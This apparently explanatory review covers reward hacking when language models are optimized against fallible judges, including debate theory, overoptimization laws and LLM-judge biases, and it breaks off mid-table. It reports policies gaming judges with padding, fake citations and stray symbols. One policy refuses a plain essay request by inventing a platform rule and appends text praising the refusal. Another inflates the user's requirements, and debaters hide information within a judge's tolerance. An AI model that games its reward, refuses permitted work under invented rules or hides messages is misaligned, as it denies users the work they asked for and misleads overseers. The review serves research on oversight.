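# How optimizing models to persuade a judge affects the judge's reliability

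## What does it mean to optimize an argument against a judge?

Developers shape large language models largely through feedback. A model produces an answer, a *judge* (a person or another language model) accepts it, scores it or prefers it to another answer, and the developer adjusts the model to earn more of the judge's approval. The model being adjusted is the *policy*, the reinforcement-learning term for whatever picks the next action, which here is the next piece of text. This works to the extent that the judge approves of good answers. But judges make mistakes, and a policy can raise its score by exploiting those mistakes instead of doing the task better. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

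*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), provides a clear example. The policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, works on competition mathematics problems. It reasons in private, then writes a solution for the judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which decides whether the final answer is right. The researchers sample eight verdicts per solution, and the policy's reward is the share in favour, so six approvals earn 0.75. When the judge solves the problems itself, it gets about two thirds of them right. The policy starts slightly below that level but soon overtakes it, and from then on the judge is marking a stronger model's work, sometimes on problems it could not have solved. The researchers had the correct answers (the *ground truth*) but used them in this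 training only to check the judge, not to reward the policy.

### Why anyone trains against a fallible judge

An answer key would make a better reward, and Kenton and colleagues grant that a developer who had one would use it. They are interested in tasks without one, such as summarizing a very long document, doing open-ended research, or trading one value off against another. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) call these non-verifiable domains in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, and observe that training for them still relies mainly on feedback from people or models. Many ordinary tasks are partly non-verifiable. For example, a test suite can check whether a program runs, but not whether another engineer could maintain it.

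The other reason is that a model's work can be too long for people to read quickly enough to supply a reward. One attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), as Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post that accompanies the paper. They expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the training of the next, in which case the judge will often be weaker than the model it judges.

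*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post on experiments with code and logic, compares optimizing an argument against a judge to paying an expert according to how good the work looks to a non-expert. On small tasks, work that looks good is usually good, but this becomes less true as the work gets harder for the non-expert to inspect.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

In *best-of-n*, the policy produces n answers y₁, …, yₙ to the same question x, the judge or a stand-in for it gives each answer a score r(x, yᵢ), and the experimenter keeps the answer with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, says the method is simple, needs no extra training and works with almost any model. It also warns that picking the highest-scoring answer can make reward hacking worse if the scores are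 flawed.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used best-of-n to produce arguers with different levels of skill. In their main comparison, they generated 16 candidate arguments at a time and used GPT-4-Turbo as a stand-in for the judge to pick the most persuasive one.

Increasing n, the number of answers drawn, increases the amount of optimization. Suppose we draw n answers with replacement from a pool of 50 ranked by score. The answer ranked k from the bottom is the best of the draws if it is drawn at least once and no higher-ranked answer is drawn, which has probability (k/50)ⁿ − ((k−1)/50)ⁿ. For the highest-scoring answer in the pool, this probability is 2% with one draw, 18% with ten and 33% with twenty. The probabilities are the same if that answer is convincing but wrong.

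Reinforcement learning on judge approval changes the weights themselves. In the version that Liu and colleagues used, one update goes as follows:

1. The policy writes eight responses to the same prompt.
2. The judge gives each response a score r between 0 and 9.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the group, computing an "advantage" Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r), where sd is the standard deviation.
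4. It then alters the weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and responses with a negative advantage less probable, with a cap on how much any one update can count.

Suppose the eight scores are 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 8. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so the response that scored 8 has an advantage of about +2.1 and the response that scored 3 has an advantage of about −1.4. The three responses that scored 5 have no effect. Because the calculation uses only the scores, a response that scores 8 by bluffing well is reinforced as strongly as one that scores 8 because it is right. Liu and colleagues repeated this process for up to 1,200 steps, each covering many prompts.

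### How well best-of-n stands in for training

Training runs are expensive, so much of the evidence on persuasion and judging comes from best-of-n sampling. There is some dispute about whether this evidence applies to trained models, and there are two good reasons to doubt that it does.

Best-of-n can only select what the policy already produces fairly often. A behaviour with probability p appears at least once in n draws with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A trick that appears in 5% of answers will be among 16 draws 56% of the time, so a judge with a weakness for it will see it often. *Steering RL Training* reports a small model that cheated, or tried to, in 0.09% of its outputs before reinforcement learning and cheated in 79% afterwards. At the starting rate, a set of 16 draws would contain an example about 1.4% of the time, so an experimenter using best-of-16 could easily have concluded that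 the problem did not exist. The reward in that study came from code tests rather than a judge, but the arithmetic is the same. Training can reach such rare behaviour because each success makes the next one a little more likely.

The other reason is that best-of-n starts afresh with every question. What fooled the judge on one problem doesn't help on the next, whereas a weight update made on one problem affects the answers to all of them. When Kenton and colleagues cut their training set to a fifth, a policy trained on the answer key improved faster on the training problems but did worse on new ones. This gap was much smaller for a policy trained on the judge's approval. They conclude that convincing a judge, and hacking it, generalizes more easily than mathematical skill does. They tentatively suggest that a judge's blind spots are much the same from one problem to the next, while the mathematics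 is more specific to each problem. If so, best-of-n leaves out the way judge-hacking would spread from one problem to others.

The research group Arcadia Alignment, which used best-of-n to study debate in 2026, responds to a more direct version of the objection, that best-of-n uses about as many samples as one step of reinforcement learning and nobody trains for only one step. It replies that best-of-n shows which way training would push. A single weight update barely changes what a policy writes, whereas selection acts on the outputs directly and moved win rates by more than 20 percentage points in the group's experiments. In some settings, ten samples were enough to raise the judge's approval while correctness fell. The group also cites an earlier comparison by Gao and colleagues, in which accuracy plotted against win rate followed a similar curve under both methods, and reinforcement learning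 went further along it. It cautions that the match is less clear with two players.

Research from EleutherAI, a research organization, gives some indirect support for reading the direction and ignoring the size. Its researchers used a different sampling method to estimate how often a model would exploit flaws in coding tests. At the first checkpoint the estimate was too low by a factor of about 100,000, but the trend over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated the exploits that later became common from those that did not. The result covers only 16 cases, most of them comparing a model trained on examples of exploits with models that were not, and the training was imitation of examples, not reinforcement learning.

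Failure in a best-of-n experiment is therefore much stronger evidence about how a judge will perform in training than success is. If a judge starts to fail when the policy gets only ten or sixteen tries, there is little reason to expect it to stay reliable through a long training run. Arcadia Alignment takes a similar view, treating success under best-of-n as necessary but not sufficient for success in training.

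### One model, a consultant or a debate

In the mathematics case, a single model argues to the judge, with no opponent, for whatever answer it has reached. Many published experiments use two other arrangements.

In *consultancy*, a single model argues for an answer assigned by the experimenter, and the judge can usually ask it questions. Khan and colleagues ran every question twice, once with the consultant defending the right answer and once with it defending a wrong one. In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers and the judge picks between them. Khan and colleagues' debates lasted three rounds, and the debaters could see each other's earlier arguments. In an asymmetric form of debate, a *generator* proposes an answer and a *critic* gets whatever share of the reward the generator loses.

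*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a variant called "double consultancy", in which the judge reads speeches for both sides together, but neither speaker has seen the other's. Since the judge reads both sides in either case, any further gain from real debate must come from refutation.

When the experimenter assigns the answer a consultant must defend, optimization can make the consultant more convincing but not more truthful. A model that picks its own answer can also win by being right more often. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested "open" versions of consultancy and debate, in which the consultant or one of the debaters argues for the answer it chose. In open consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant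 had chosen rightly or wrongly. Training on those judgments would be close to useless, since it would reinforce the consultant's errors along with its correct answers. In open debate, the judge was slightly worse at accepting right choices but much better at catching wrong ones.

Whether open or assigned consultancy is more realistic depends on the use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to the everyday situation of deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Open consultancy seems closer to that situation, because nobody instructs a chatbot to defend a wrong answer half the time, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) uses it as the basis for its experiments. The even split in assigned consultancy is deliberately harsh. The 2024 paper by Kenton and colleagues describes it as a worst case and acknowledges that it makes consultancy an easy baseline for debate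 to beat.

### Measuring what the judge gets wrong

In a hypothetical experiment, a judge accepts or rejects 100 answers, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong. The experimenter then optimizes the presentation of each answer for the judge's approval, without changing the answer itself, and shows them all to the same judge again.

| | Before optimization | After optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 48 | 54 |
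| Right answers rejected | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 | 28 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 30 | 12 |
| **Judge accuracy** | 78% | 66% |
| **False positive rate** | 25% | 70% |
| **Win rate** | 58% | 82% |

*Judge accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match the ground truth. It falls from 78 out of 100 (48 + 30) before optimization to 66 out of 100 (54 + 12) after. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, which rises from 10 out of 40 to 28 out of 40. The *win rate* is the share of all answers that the judge accepts, whether they are right or wrong.

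After optimization, the judge accepted 6 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones. All 24 raise the win rate, but accuracy falls by 12 points because the right acceptances add to it and the wrong ones subtract from it. With the answers held fixed and no acceptances lost, accuracy falls whenever most of the new acceptances are wrong answers. Khan and colleagues observed this pattern in consultancy, where judge accuracy dropped as consultants' win rates climbed. If a consultant always wins and is wrong half the time, the judge's accuracy is 50%.

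Accuracy alone can also hide the damage. Suppose training had also improved the policy, so that 80 of its 100 answers were right, while the judge still accepted 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, as in the right-hand column. The judge's accuracy would return to its original 78%, even though it would now accept most of the wrong answers. *When does debate help a weak judge?* raises the related problem that one-sided arguments make judges more likely to agree, while raw accuracy does not show in which direction they err. In their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues instead used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is calculated from all four counts and is 1 for perfect judgment and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. It is 0.55 for the left-hand column and 0.26 for the right, and it would be 0.23 for the improved policy with the gullible judge.

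In a debate between assigned sides, one side always defends the correct answer, so the judge's accuracy is that side's win rate. Debaters' skill needs a separate measure. Khan and colleagues have two debaters each argue both sides of every question, and call one more *persuasive* if it wins more than half the time. Computing this win rate doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a developer who lacks them could also optimize for it.

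## Why might optimization help false arguments, and why might it help true ones?

Optimizing models to persuade a fallible judge produces more arguments that win on merit and more that win because the judge makes mistakes. Theory cannot predict which kind will increase faster for a particular judge, but it helps identify the factors that determine this.

### Selecting on an imperfect score

Most later work starts from an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers used *reward models*, which are judges trained on pairs of answers to predict which one a person would prefer. Having people grade every answer would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold judge, took their place. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used the labels to train smaller judges with 3 million to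 3 billion parameters. They then trained a GPT-3 model to score highly with one of the small judges and tracked the scores from both judges. At first both scores rose. Later the score from the small judge kept rising while the score from the gold judge levelled off and fell, a pattern they call *overoptimization*.

They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far optimization had moved the policy. This is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers y that the optimized policy π writes, where π₀ is the policy before optimization. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that used to be rare. Their distance d is the square root of the KL divergence.

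For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n−1)/n. If u is the fraction of possible answers that a given answer outscores, then u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw and has density nuⁿ⁻¹ for the best of n draws. Averaging log(nuⁿ⁻¹) over the winning draws gives the formula. The divergence is about 1.8 for best-of-16, 5.9 for best-of-1,000 and 10 for best-of-60,000, so even very large samples move the policy only a modest distance.

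The gold scores fitted two simple curves, where R is the gain over the starting policy:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the judge. Roughly, a is how fast quality improves at first and b is how strongly overoptimization reduces the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the starting quality at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to the starting quality at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

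Larger judges had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimization. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even the larger judges did little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more. Adding a penalty on KL divergence to the reward, a common precaution, only had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so d is a poor way to compare the two methods.

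Gao and colleagues warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate the judge deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for policies that can. Models in 2026 are far more capable than GPT-3, so this warning matters more now.

### What later work kept and changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. Overoptimization can therefore occur even without an explicit judge.

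The KL formula for best-of-n is only an upper bound on the true divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which a policy has just two equally likely answers. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, because once the better answer wins nearly every time, further draws change almost nothing. The formula still grows without limit as n increases, because it is based on the assumption that there is always a slightly better answer left to find.

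*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a clean rule for the effect of training data, which the original work lacked. It shows that the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons the judge learned from and K is the KL divergence by which the policy may move. Once K passes about log M, the judge's training data limits the gain, and further optimization risks making the answers worse. For best-of-n, this means roughly that n should grow no faster than M.

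They tested the rule with a gold judge of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score closely followed √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, and the pattern held when a third of the labels were randomly flipped. But increasing M from 3,000 to 300,000 raises √log M by only about a quarter, so a developer can't expect more preference data to allow much more optimization.

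### Why true quality falls instead of levelling off

Suppose the judge's score is true quality plus random noise. Selecting answers with high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, the average share of a rise in score that reflects real quality is Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, half of the rise is real. More selection therefore never makes the answers worse on average, though they improve less than their scores suggest.

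Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of noise can't explain a fall. They attribute most of the fall to answers being unlike those the judge was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout its training data, the judge may learn to always prefer longer answers, and selection will then favor answers that are longer than is useful.

If the judge's errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are rare but not negligible, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can lead to "catastrophic Goodhart", in which the judge's score climbs very high while true quality does not improve at all. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that best-of-n avoids the severe form of this for a broad family of distributions, because the highest of n scores can grow only as fast as a power of log n. This is another reason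 to treat a judge's success under best-of-n as weak evidence about training.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a policy writes a pool of arguments, 60% of which are true. The judge scores true arguments higher on average, with a mean of 1 against 0 for false ones. Both sets of scores are normally distributed, but the scores of false arguments vary more, with a standard deviation of 1.5 against 1 for true arguments.

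Bayes' rule gives the probability that an argument with score s is true as 0.6·f_T(s) / (0.6·f_T(s) + 0.4·f_F(s)), where f_T and f_F are the bell curves for true and false arguments.

| Judge's score | Chance that an argument with this score is true | Share of the pool scoring at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 40% |
| 2 | 77% | 13% |
| 3 | 69% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 47% | 0.23% |
| 5 | 16% | 0.02% |

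Mild selection helps, since an argument that scores 2 is more likely to be true than one picked at random. At higher scores the probability of truth falls, and above about 3.5 an argument is less likely to be true than a random one. Fewer than one argument in a hundred scores that high, so someone who tested this judge on ordinary arguments would see almost none of the cases that heavy optimization produces and would conclude that the judge was fairly reliable.

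The reversal comes entirely from the difference in spread. If true and false arguments both had a standard deviation of 1, the chance that an argument is true would keep rising with its score and would reach 99% at a score of 5. If the true arguments had the wider spread, that chance would already be 97% at a score of 3.

The same numbers can apply to a debate with assigned sides, in which one debater draws n true arguments, the other draws n false ones, and each submits its best.

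| Draws per side | Average best true score | Average best false score | True side's lead | Lead with the spreads swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.03 | 1.54 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 2.65 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 64 | 3.34 | 3.52 | −0.2 | 2.2 |

The true side starts one point ahead and loses its lead somewhere between 25 and 30 draws. If the spreads are swapped, the same optimization more than doubles the true side's lead. In general, the lead is (μ_T − μ_F) + (σ_T − σ_F)·Eₙ, where μ and σ are each side's mean and standard deviation, and Eₙ is the average highest value in n draws from a standard normal distribution (1.03, 1.77 and 2.34 for 4, 16 and 64 draws). Optimization doesn't change the first term but increases the size of the second. The long-run lead therefore depends on which side has more room to improve, which we can't infer from a judge's initial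 preference for the truth.

Optimization might help false arguments because someone defending a falsehood can invent whatever evidence suits the judge. But a longer search through the facts should turn up more support for a true claim than for a false one, which would help true arguments. Researchers have measured the *honest advantage*, which is the extra persuasiveness of a model arguing for the true answer, in debates between models. They have also compared true and false claims in studies with people.

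A debater with the weaker case also has a reason to take risks. *AI safety via debate*, the 2018 paper that proposed debate as a training method, compares this to the board game Go, where a player who is behind may start a large, risky fight that lowers their expected score but raises their chance of winning. When the verdict is only win or lose, a debater who expects to lose has the same reason to gamble on a misleading claim. The paper suggests that judges could give graded scores instead, which would penalize gambles that are bad on average.

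### The case that lying is harder than refuting a lie

The worked example scores each argument separately. In a real debate, an argument can also lower the opponent's score, and the theoretical case that debate favors the truth depends on this.

The central claim of *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) is that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper stresses that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. In the game it proposes, each debater chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

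"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters answering a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point. But if each debater always makes the strongest available reply, the judge needs to follow only this one line of argument, not every consideration for and against every destination.

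Counting prime numbers shows why refuting a false claim takes little work. Suppose that Alice gives a false count of the primes below a million. Bob asks her to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. At least one of these must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half in turn, and so on. After about 20 splits, they have narrowed the error down to a single number out of the million, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

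Optimization favours the truth if stronger debaters generally find more of the flaws in their opponents' cases, because a false answer then becomes harder to defend as both sides improve. This requires the two debaters to be about equally strong, since a much stronger one might tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Researchers usually keep them matched by training one model to play both sides.

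Irving and colleagues support the claim with a theorem. A judge with limited time who can only check a proposed solution can handle problems in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can handle PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomical amount of time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to check very few steps of such a debate, a number that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

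"AI safety via debate" also describes a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. When the six pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. That rate dropped to 74.4% if the liar didn't have to name its false digit in advance. The experiment favours debate because the liar could select pixels but not fake them, whereas a language model can make up a quotation or a calculation.

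### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half of Alice's count is wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that real debates fail without this assumption. They had people debate physics questions under rules designed to stop evasion and ambiguity, but a dishonest debater could often build an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a fatal error that neither debater can locate, even though both know the conclusion is false.

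They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A standard test quickly shows that it isn't prime. A liar who claims it is prime can argue that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these statements must be false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which. Anyone who could do so for every X could find the factors, and a widely used form of encryption relies on their being hard to find.

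Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would cause trouble, since the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. The physics questions worry them more, because there the dishonest arguments looked just like honest ones. As far as they could tell, a debater could build such a dishonest argument for every physics question they had been studying.

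A debater can argue for a wrong answer without much skill. It picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right but has about an even chance of being true otherwise. It argues that the sub-claim is true and supports the answer, then repeats the process. After enough rounds, some of the sub-claims are almost certainly false, and together they can support nearly any answer. The debater can't identify the false ones either, so questioning it won't reveal them.

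Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the error. The opponent can't locate the error either, and can only say that there is a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest opponent could say the same about a correct argument of 1,000 steps, and the judge's checks would look much the same in both cases. The judge must therefore either trust long arguments and let false ones through, or distrust them and reject true ones. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would find a flaw in it, either because the argument is short or because it would take many errors to overturn it. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of this kind.

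The human debaters found this tactic without being trained to use it. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) take this as a sign that optimization might often lead models to it too. That seems plausible, since training that rewards winning will reward an unanswerable argument whether or not it is sound, but experiments with people can't show how often trained models would find the tactic.

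### Theoretical replies to obfuscation

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the honest side wins using limited computation. However, the debater must write out the complete argument in steps that a person could check. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part of the code works.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this by changing what the opponent has to do. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each sub-claim a probability of being true, and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover must then pick a probability it claims is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever sub-claim the prover picks is probably true,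 in which case the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and the prover gains very little from the obfuscated argument.

They prove that the estimator can win on average against any dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover, at least when each claim splits into only a few sub-claims. Beyond that, the computation it needs rises exponentially with the number of sub-claims.

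An honest prover gets a weaker guarantee, because its argument must be *stable*. This means that if each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some small number ρ. A claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do, has ρ = 4. A proof with 100 essential steps has ρ = 100, because an error in any step invalidates it. The method reduces the harm from obfuscation by accepting fewer false arguments, but it also rejects correct arguments that are too fragile. The researchers suggest that debaters could use proof-checking software for mathematical sub-claims and keep debate for messier evidence. In July 2026 they corrected an error in their main theorem that came from their original definition of stability.

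Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, offer a simpler method for the same class of problems. Alice says which of her sub-claims are true. Bob can either show that her conclusion depends too delicately on them, in which case she loses, or choose one to examine further. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her, when no more than half do. She must then have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks at random among the papers she counts as support, he has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of picking one of these. If she had instead claimed the support of 50 papers out of 99, a single error could reverse the result, and Bob would win by pointing that out.

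When the sub-claims have their own sub-claims, Bob has to pick a false one at every level. If he has a one in four chance at each of five levels, he succeeds in about one debate in 1,000. But if every claim rests on 99 others, the full tree has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom, so repeating the debate a few thousand times takes far less work than checking them all.

Under this method, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other debater does. The earlier guarantee held only on average over many questions, and the estimator's winning strategy depended on what the prover did. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgment as a black box that returns answers.

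However, a debater may be able to pursue other aims even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many different arguments can win the same debate, so a debater can choose among them for its own reasons. They studied a form of debate in which one side reports a probability at each step and the judge tolerates small errors. A debater can adjust its reports within that tolerance to convey information unrelated to the question and still win. Each adjustment reveals very little, but the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Checking for persistent bias across several rounds reduces this particular leak.

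The larger gap in the theory is that the obfuscation proofs assume a person answers the final, small question correctly. The judges in the reward-model experiments make errors that a policy can find and exploit, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors in human judgment among the problems they leave open. A debate can reduce a dispute to one simple claim and still end in the wrong verdict if one side has learned to exploit a consistent weakness in the judge. Kenton and colleagues saw this in early debate-training runs with a judge that favoured long answers. Critics with no word limit wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time.

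## What does a model learn when an LLM judge is its only reward?

A policy trained only on a judge's approval can learn to supply whatever the judge overvalues, as the critics did with length. Researchers have catalogued many such weaknesses in LLM judges. These weaknesses suggest what a policy might exploit, but they have been a poor guide to what policies learn.

### The biases of LLM judges

Researchers test a judge for bias by altering an answer in a way that shouldn't affect the verdict and checking whether the verdict changes. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran this test on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. They also sent every unaltered prompt twice so they could subtract the verdict changes that happen by chance.

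The two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, changed 37% and 21% of their verdicts when the order of the two answers was swapped, while none of the 2026 judges changed more than 6%. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred padded answers, but the 2026 judges marked padding down, sometimes so heavily that they rejected the better answer after the researchers padded it. However, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three models still preferred padded answers, while Claude preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was neutral. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges of combined text and images were even more sensitive to length than to order.

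Tone and claims of authority sway the newer judges as much as the older ones. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, although the rewrites may also have made the answers less clear. Adding an invented citation to the better answer cut accuracy from 66% to 41%. Other researchers worry that tone and citations can instead lead judges to favor wrong answers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a confident tone among the features judges reward even when the content is wrong, and *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests judges' trust in authority by adding fabricated citations and scholarly jargon to wrong answers.

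For a policy in training, the direction of a bias matters a great deal. The policy controls only its own answer, so it can exploit a cue that the judge rewards simply by adding it. A cue that the judge punishes offers no such opening, though it can still do harm. If a judge marked down every answer with a citation, training would teach the policy to stop citing sources. (The citations in these tests were fake and some were implausible, so judges may treat real ones differently.)

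Biases too small to change a verdict also matter when the reward is the judge's score, because reinforcement learning favours anything that raises the score. In tests of citations, emotional tone, claimed majorities and changes of order, the typical decision model kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 10 percentage points on about a fifth of the prompts, a shift that can't be seen from the verdicts alone.

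Turning a language model into a scoring model may make it more biased. When a prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 more verdicts in 100 than chance would explain, while two decision models built on it changed 26 and 27 more. Lukassen and colleagues can't tell whether the extra training or the lack of a written explanation caused the difference.

A judge may also come to agree with whoever is arguing. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, had four models argue for false facts, such as that a writer had worked in Paris instead of Munich, with the same four models as listeners. Even the most successful persuader struggled to convince its listeners more than half the time. They then trained three of the models on pairs of arguments for the same false claim, one that had convinced the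 listener and one that had failed. The success rate rose, and because every claim was false, each extra success was a false positive. The models were small or are now old, and GPT-4o was by far the hardest to convince.

The crudest weakness is accepting answers with no content. In mathematics training, the judge is often given the correct answer and only has to decide whether the policy's answer matches. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested seven such judges on 14 kinds of non-answer, including stray symbols, gibberish, bare claims to be correct, and phrases that introduce a solution and then stop. One judge accepted a single stray symbol on 63% of problems, despite being about 98% accurate on ordinary answers. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer and much larger model, accepted the same symbol on 85% of problems but almost none of the other non-answers. xVerify, a small specialist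 judge, accepted each of the 14 on at most 0.4% of problems.

### Judges that reason and judges that don't

Liu and colleagues studied what long training does to judges of open-ended writing, which has no correct answer to compare with. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a stronger model as the gold judge. This was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges, Qwen3 models with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, to predict those scores.

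Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. The reasoning judges were trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. The researchers then used each judge as the only reward for training policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters. As training went on, the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

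Every judge that didn't reason failed as a reward. Most policies eventually got the top score of 9 from the judge they trained against, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then collapsed. Larger judges took longer to fail, and the gold judge's scores peaked higher, but the 14-billion-parameter judge failed too. A KL penalty didn't prevent the failure at any strength tested, which agrees with what Gao and colleagues had found.

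With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. By the usual standard of a gold-judge experiment, this was a success because the reward and the stand-in for true quality rose together.

The policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B had largely stopped doing what users asked. When a prompt asked for a 350-word essay on habits worth changing, the policy refused, citing a platform rule it had invented to fit the request. It then added text, laid out as if the answer had already ended, that quoted the rule and praised the refusal. The gold judge's reasoning treated the invented rule as real, and the judge gave the answer a 9. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs and found the same strategy throughout. This fits Kenton and colleagues' suggestion that a judge's blind spots are similar across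 problems.

The judge's instructions already warned about answers crafted to win a high score, because earlier runs had produced some. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to describe this trick, and the gold judge still missed it.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, the policy won about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons. That score placed the 8-billion-parameter policy ahead of Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3, both far stronger models. The policy scored only 39% on the benchmark's harder technical questions.

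A second Llama policy, trained against a judge that compares two answers instead of scoring one, did better there. It learned to restate the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and to mark the rival answer down for missing them. The policy scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on the technical questions, about the same as o3. The policies trained from the two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, so a policy's score depends partly on the model it starts from.

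### Why the judges' test scores were misleading

A developer would normally test a judge on a fixed set of answers before using it in training. Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 answers, using a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge used as the reward | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores late in training |
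|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
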